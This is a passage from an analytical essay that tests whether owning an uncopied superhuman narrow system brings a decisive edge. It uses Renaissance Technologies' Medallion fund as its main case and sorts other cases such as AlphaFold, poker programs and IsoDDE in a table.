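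The licence has not obviously changed how armies plan. G2Xchange carries an undated American call for proposals that describes military planning as slow, dependent on people, and limited to a "vanishingly small fraction" of the possible courses of action. Such calls have to stress the problem they want solved, and any successful system might be secret. The call also gives a reason why progress would be slow even without rivals. Many learning methods need large sets of labelled examples, and no such data exists for future wars. In poker, the program could generate its own data because the rules specify exactly what happens after every bet.

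### The Medallion fund

Renaissance Technologies, which the mathematician James Simons founded near New York in 1982, has kept its share-trading methods secret for decades in a business where skill directly earns money. Its Medallion fund earned an average of 66% a year before fees and about 39% after them from 1988 to 2023, with no losing years, according to Faster Than Normal's *The Number That Shouldn't Exist*. The American share market returned roughly 10% a year over the same period.

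Renaissance doesn't publish Medallion's results, so all figures for its returns are second-hand, but separate accounts roughly agree. 24/7 Wall St.'s *The Greatest Fund Ever?* (2026) gives returns of about 62% before fees for the years up to 2010, when Simons stepped back from daily management, and 75% to 80% afterwards. Fortune (2024) reports that many competitors tried and failed to reproduce the fund's methods. If that is right, Medallion's lead has lasted more than 35 years, far longer than any in Go, chess or protein prediction.

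Medallion only partly counts as a superhuman narrow system. In its favour, it does one kind of task, and the asset manager Monchau attributes its success mainly to its algorithms. Its returns are also far above those of the best-known human investors. Warren Buffett's company, Berkshire Hathaway, made about 20% a year over a similar period, but Buffett invests far more money and holds shares for years, so the two are hardly doing the same job. Medallion is also a fund that depends on people as well as programs. The firm has to keep recruiting mathematicians and physicists to revise its strategies, and nobody outside can test how well the algorithms would do without them. Medallion is best seen as a firm that has owned a long series of narrow systems, each probably better than any person at short-term trading.

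This long lead brought little power, which is the important fact for the diffusion explanation. If $10 billion had grown at 39% a year for 20 years, it would have become more than $7 trillion, enough to buy a large part of the American share market. But Financial Advisor describes Medallion as a $10 billion fund open only to the firm's insiders, and Freenance's *Renaissance Technologies* explains that the firm keeps it small because its strategies work only with limited amounts of money.

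The market limits how much a fund can earn from a prediction. Suppose a fund's program correctly predicts that a share will rise from $100 to $100.10 within the hour. A small purchase earns ten cents a share. A very large purchase pushes up the price while the fund is still buying, and once the price reaches $100.10 there is nothing left to earn. Better predictions help, but keeping the program secret does not remove this limit.

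So Medallion's profits could not compound for long. A $10 billion fund that earns 66% makes $6.6 billion, and if it pays that out, it makes about the same the next year. investingLive's *Not even the greatest hedge fund in history dodged the rout* (2020) put Medallion's total gains at $100 billion. Millennium Management, a rival firm, manages $83.5 billion and gained 10.5% in 2025, according to Fortune (2026). That is a profit of roughly $8 billion, more than Medallion would make in an average year, from a return less than a sixth as high.

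Renaissance also runs an institutional equities fund that is open to outside investors and managed nearly $36 billion at the start of 2020, according to Institutional Investor's *Renaissance Continues to Surge*. This fund fell 17% in March 2020, even though the firm could draw on the same staff and secrets, and Freenance gives its average return as 10% to 12% a year. InvestmentNews reports that the firm trailed its rivals AQR and Man Group in 2025. Renaissance might be saving its best ideas for its employees' money, but it keeps that money to about $10 billion, so those ideas probably don't work on a larger scale.

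Copying may have slightly limited even the Medallion fund. Other trading firms look for some of the same patterns, and each one they find leaves less profit for Medallion. Without those competitors, the fund might have been several times larger. It still would not have dominated finance, because the share-pricing errors it exploits are small compared with the market.

The fund did make its owners rich enough to have political influence. In the 2016 American election, Simons was one of the largest donors to the Democrats, and Robert Mercer, who was then helping to run the firm, was one of the largest to the Republicans. But many billionaires can have that kind of influence, whatever the source of their money.

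### Sorting the cases

The table sorts the cases by whether rivals matched the system and by how much the skill was worth outside the task.

| | Low stakes | High stakes |
|---|---|---|
| Rivals matched it | AlphaGo Zero; AlphaZero in chess | AlphaFold 2; AlphaFold 3; poker programs |
| Rivals did not match it | Gran Turismo Sophy | Medallion; IsoDDE so far, except on antibodies; large advertising and recommendation systems |

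Only the cases in the right-hand column, where the systems were valuable, can test the diffusion explanation. If it is correct, the owners of these systems should have gained a decisive edge when rivals failed to match them, but not when rivals succeeded. The low-stakes cases fit any explanation, because their owners had little to gain whether or not rivals caught up.

None of the owners in the three cases at the top right gained a decisive edge, but this doesn't show whether copying was the reason, because something else would have been enough to prevent it in each case. DeepMind gave AlphaFold 2 away, AlphaFold 3 serves a business in which most products fail, and poker players can stop playing.

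The bottom right matters most, but its three entries are all imperfect evidence. Medallion went decades without being successfully copied, and it became rich but not dominant. IsoDDE is only ten months old. The advertising and recommendation systems of companies such as Google and Meta fit the explanation best, because rivals could not copy their data and users, and the companies have kept their hold on the market. However, those users might have protected the companies even if their software had been ordinary.

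One well-documented case can show that a long, exclusive and profitable lead isn't always enough for dominance, but not how often it would be enough. This case also comes from trading, which may be unusual in having so firm a limit on the money that skill can earn.

The cell may also be nearly empty because copying works. More rivals copy valuable systems than worthless ones, so most valuable systems end up in the row above. Others may belong in the bottom row but remain unknown because a company or a government has kept them secret. History has therefore provided few chances to test the diffusion explanation. That leaves the last premise open, but it doesn't show that owners of valuable, uncopied systems would have gained a decisive edge.

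IsoDDE may eventually be a better test, because its owner, Isomorphic, wants to profit from it and reveals almost nothing about how it works. But Isomorphic's first drugs are unlikely to finish their trials before about 2030, and rivals have until then to match IsoDDE on small molecules.
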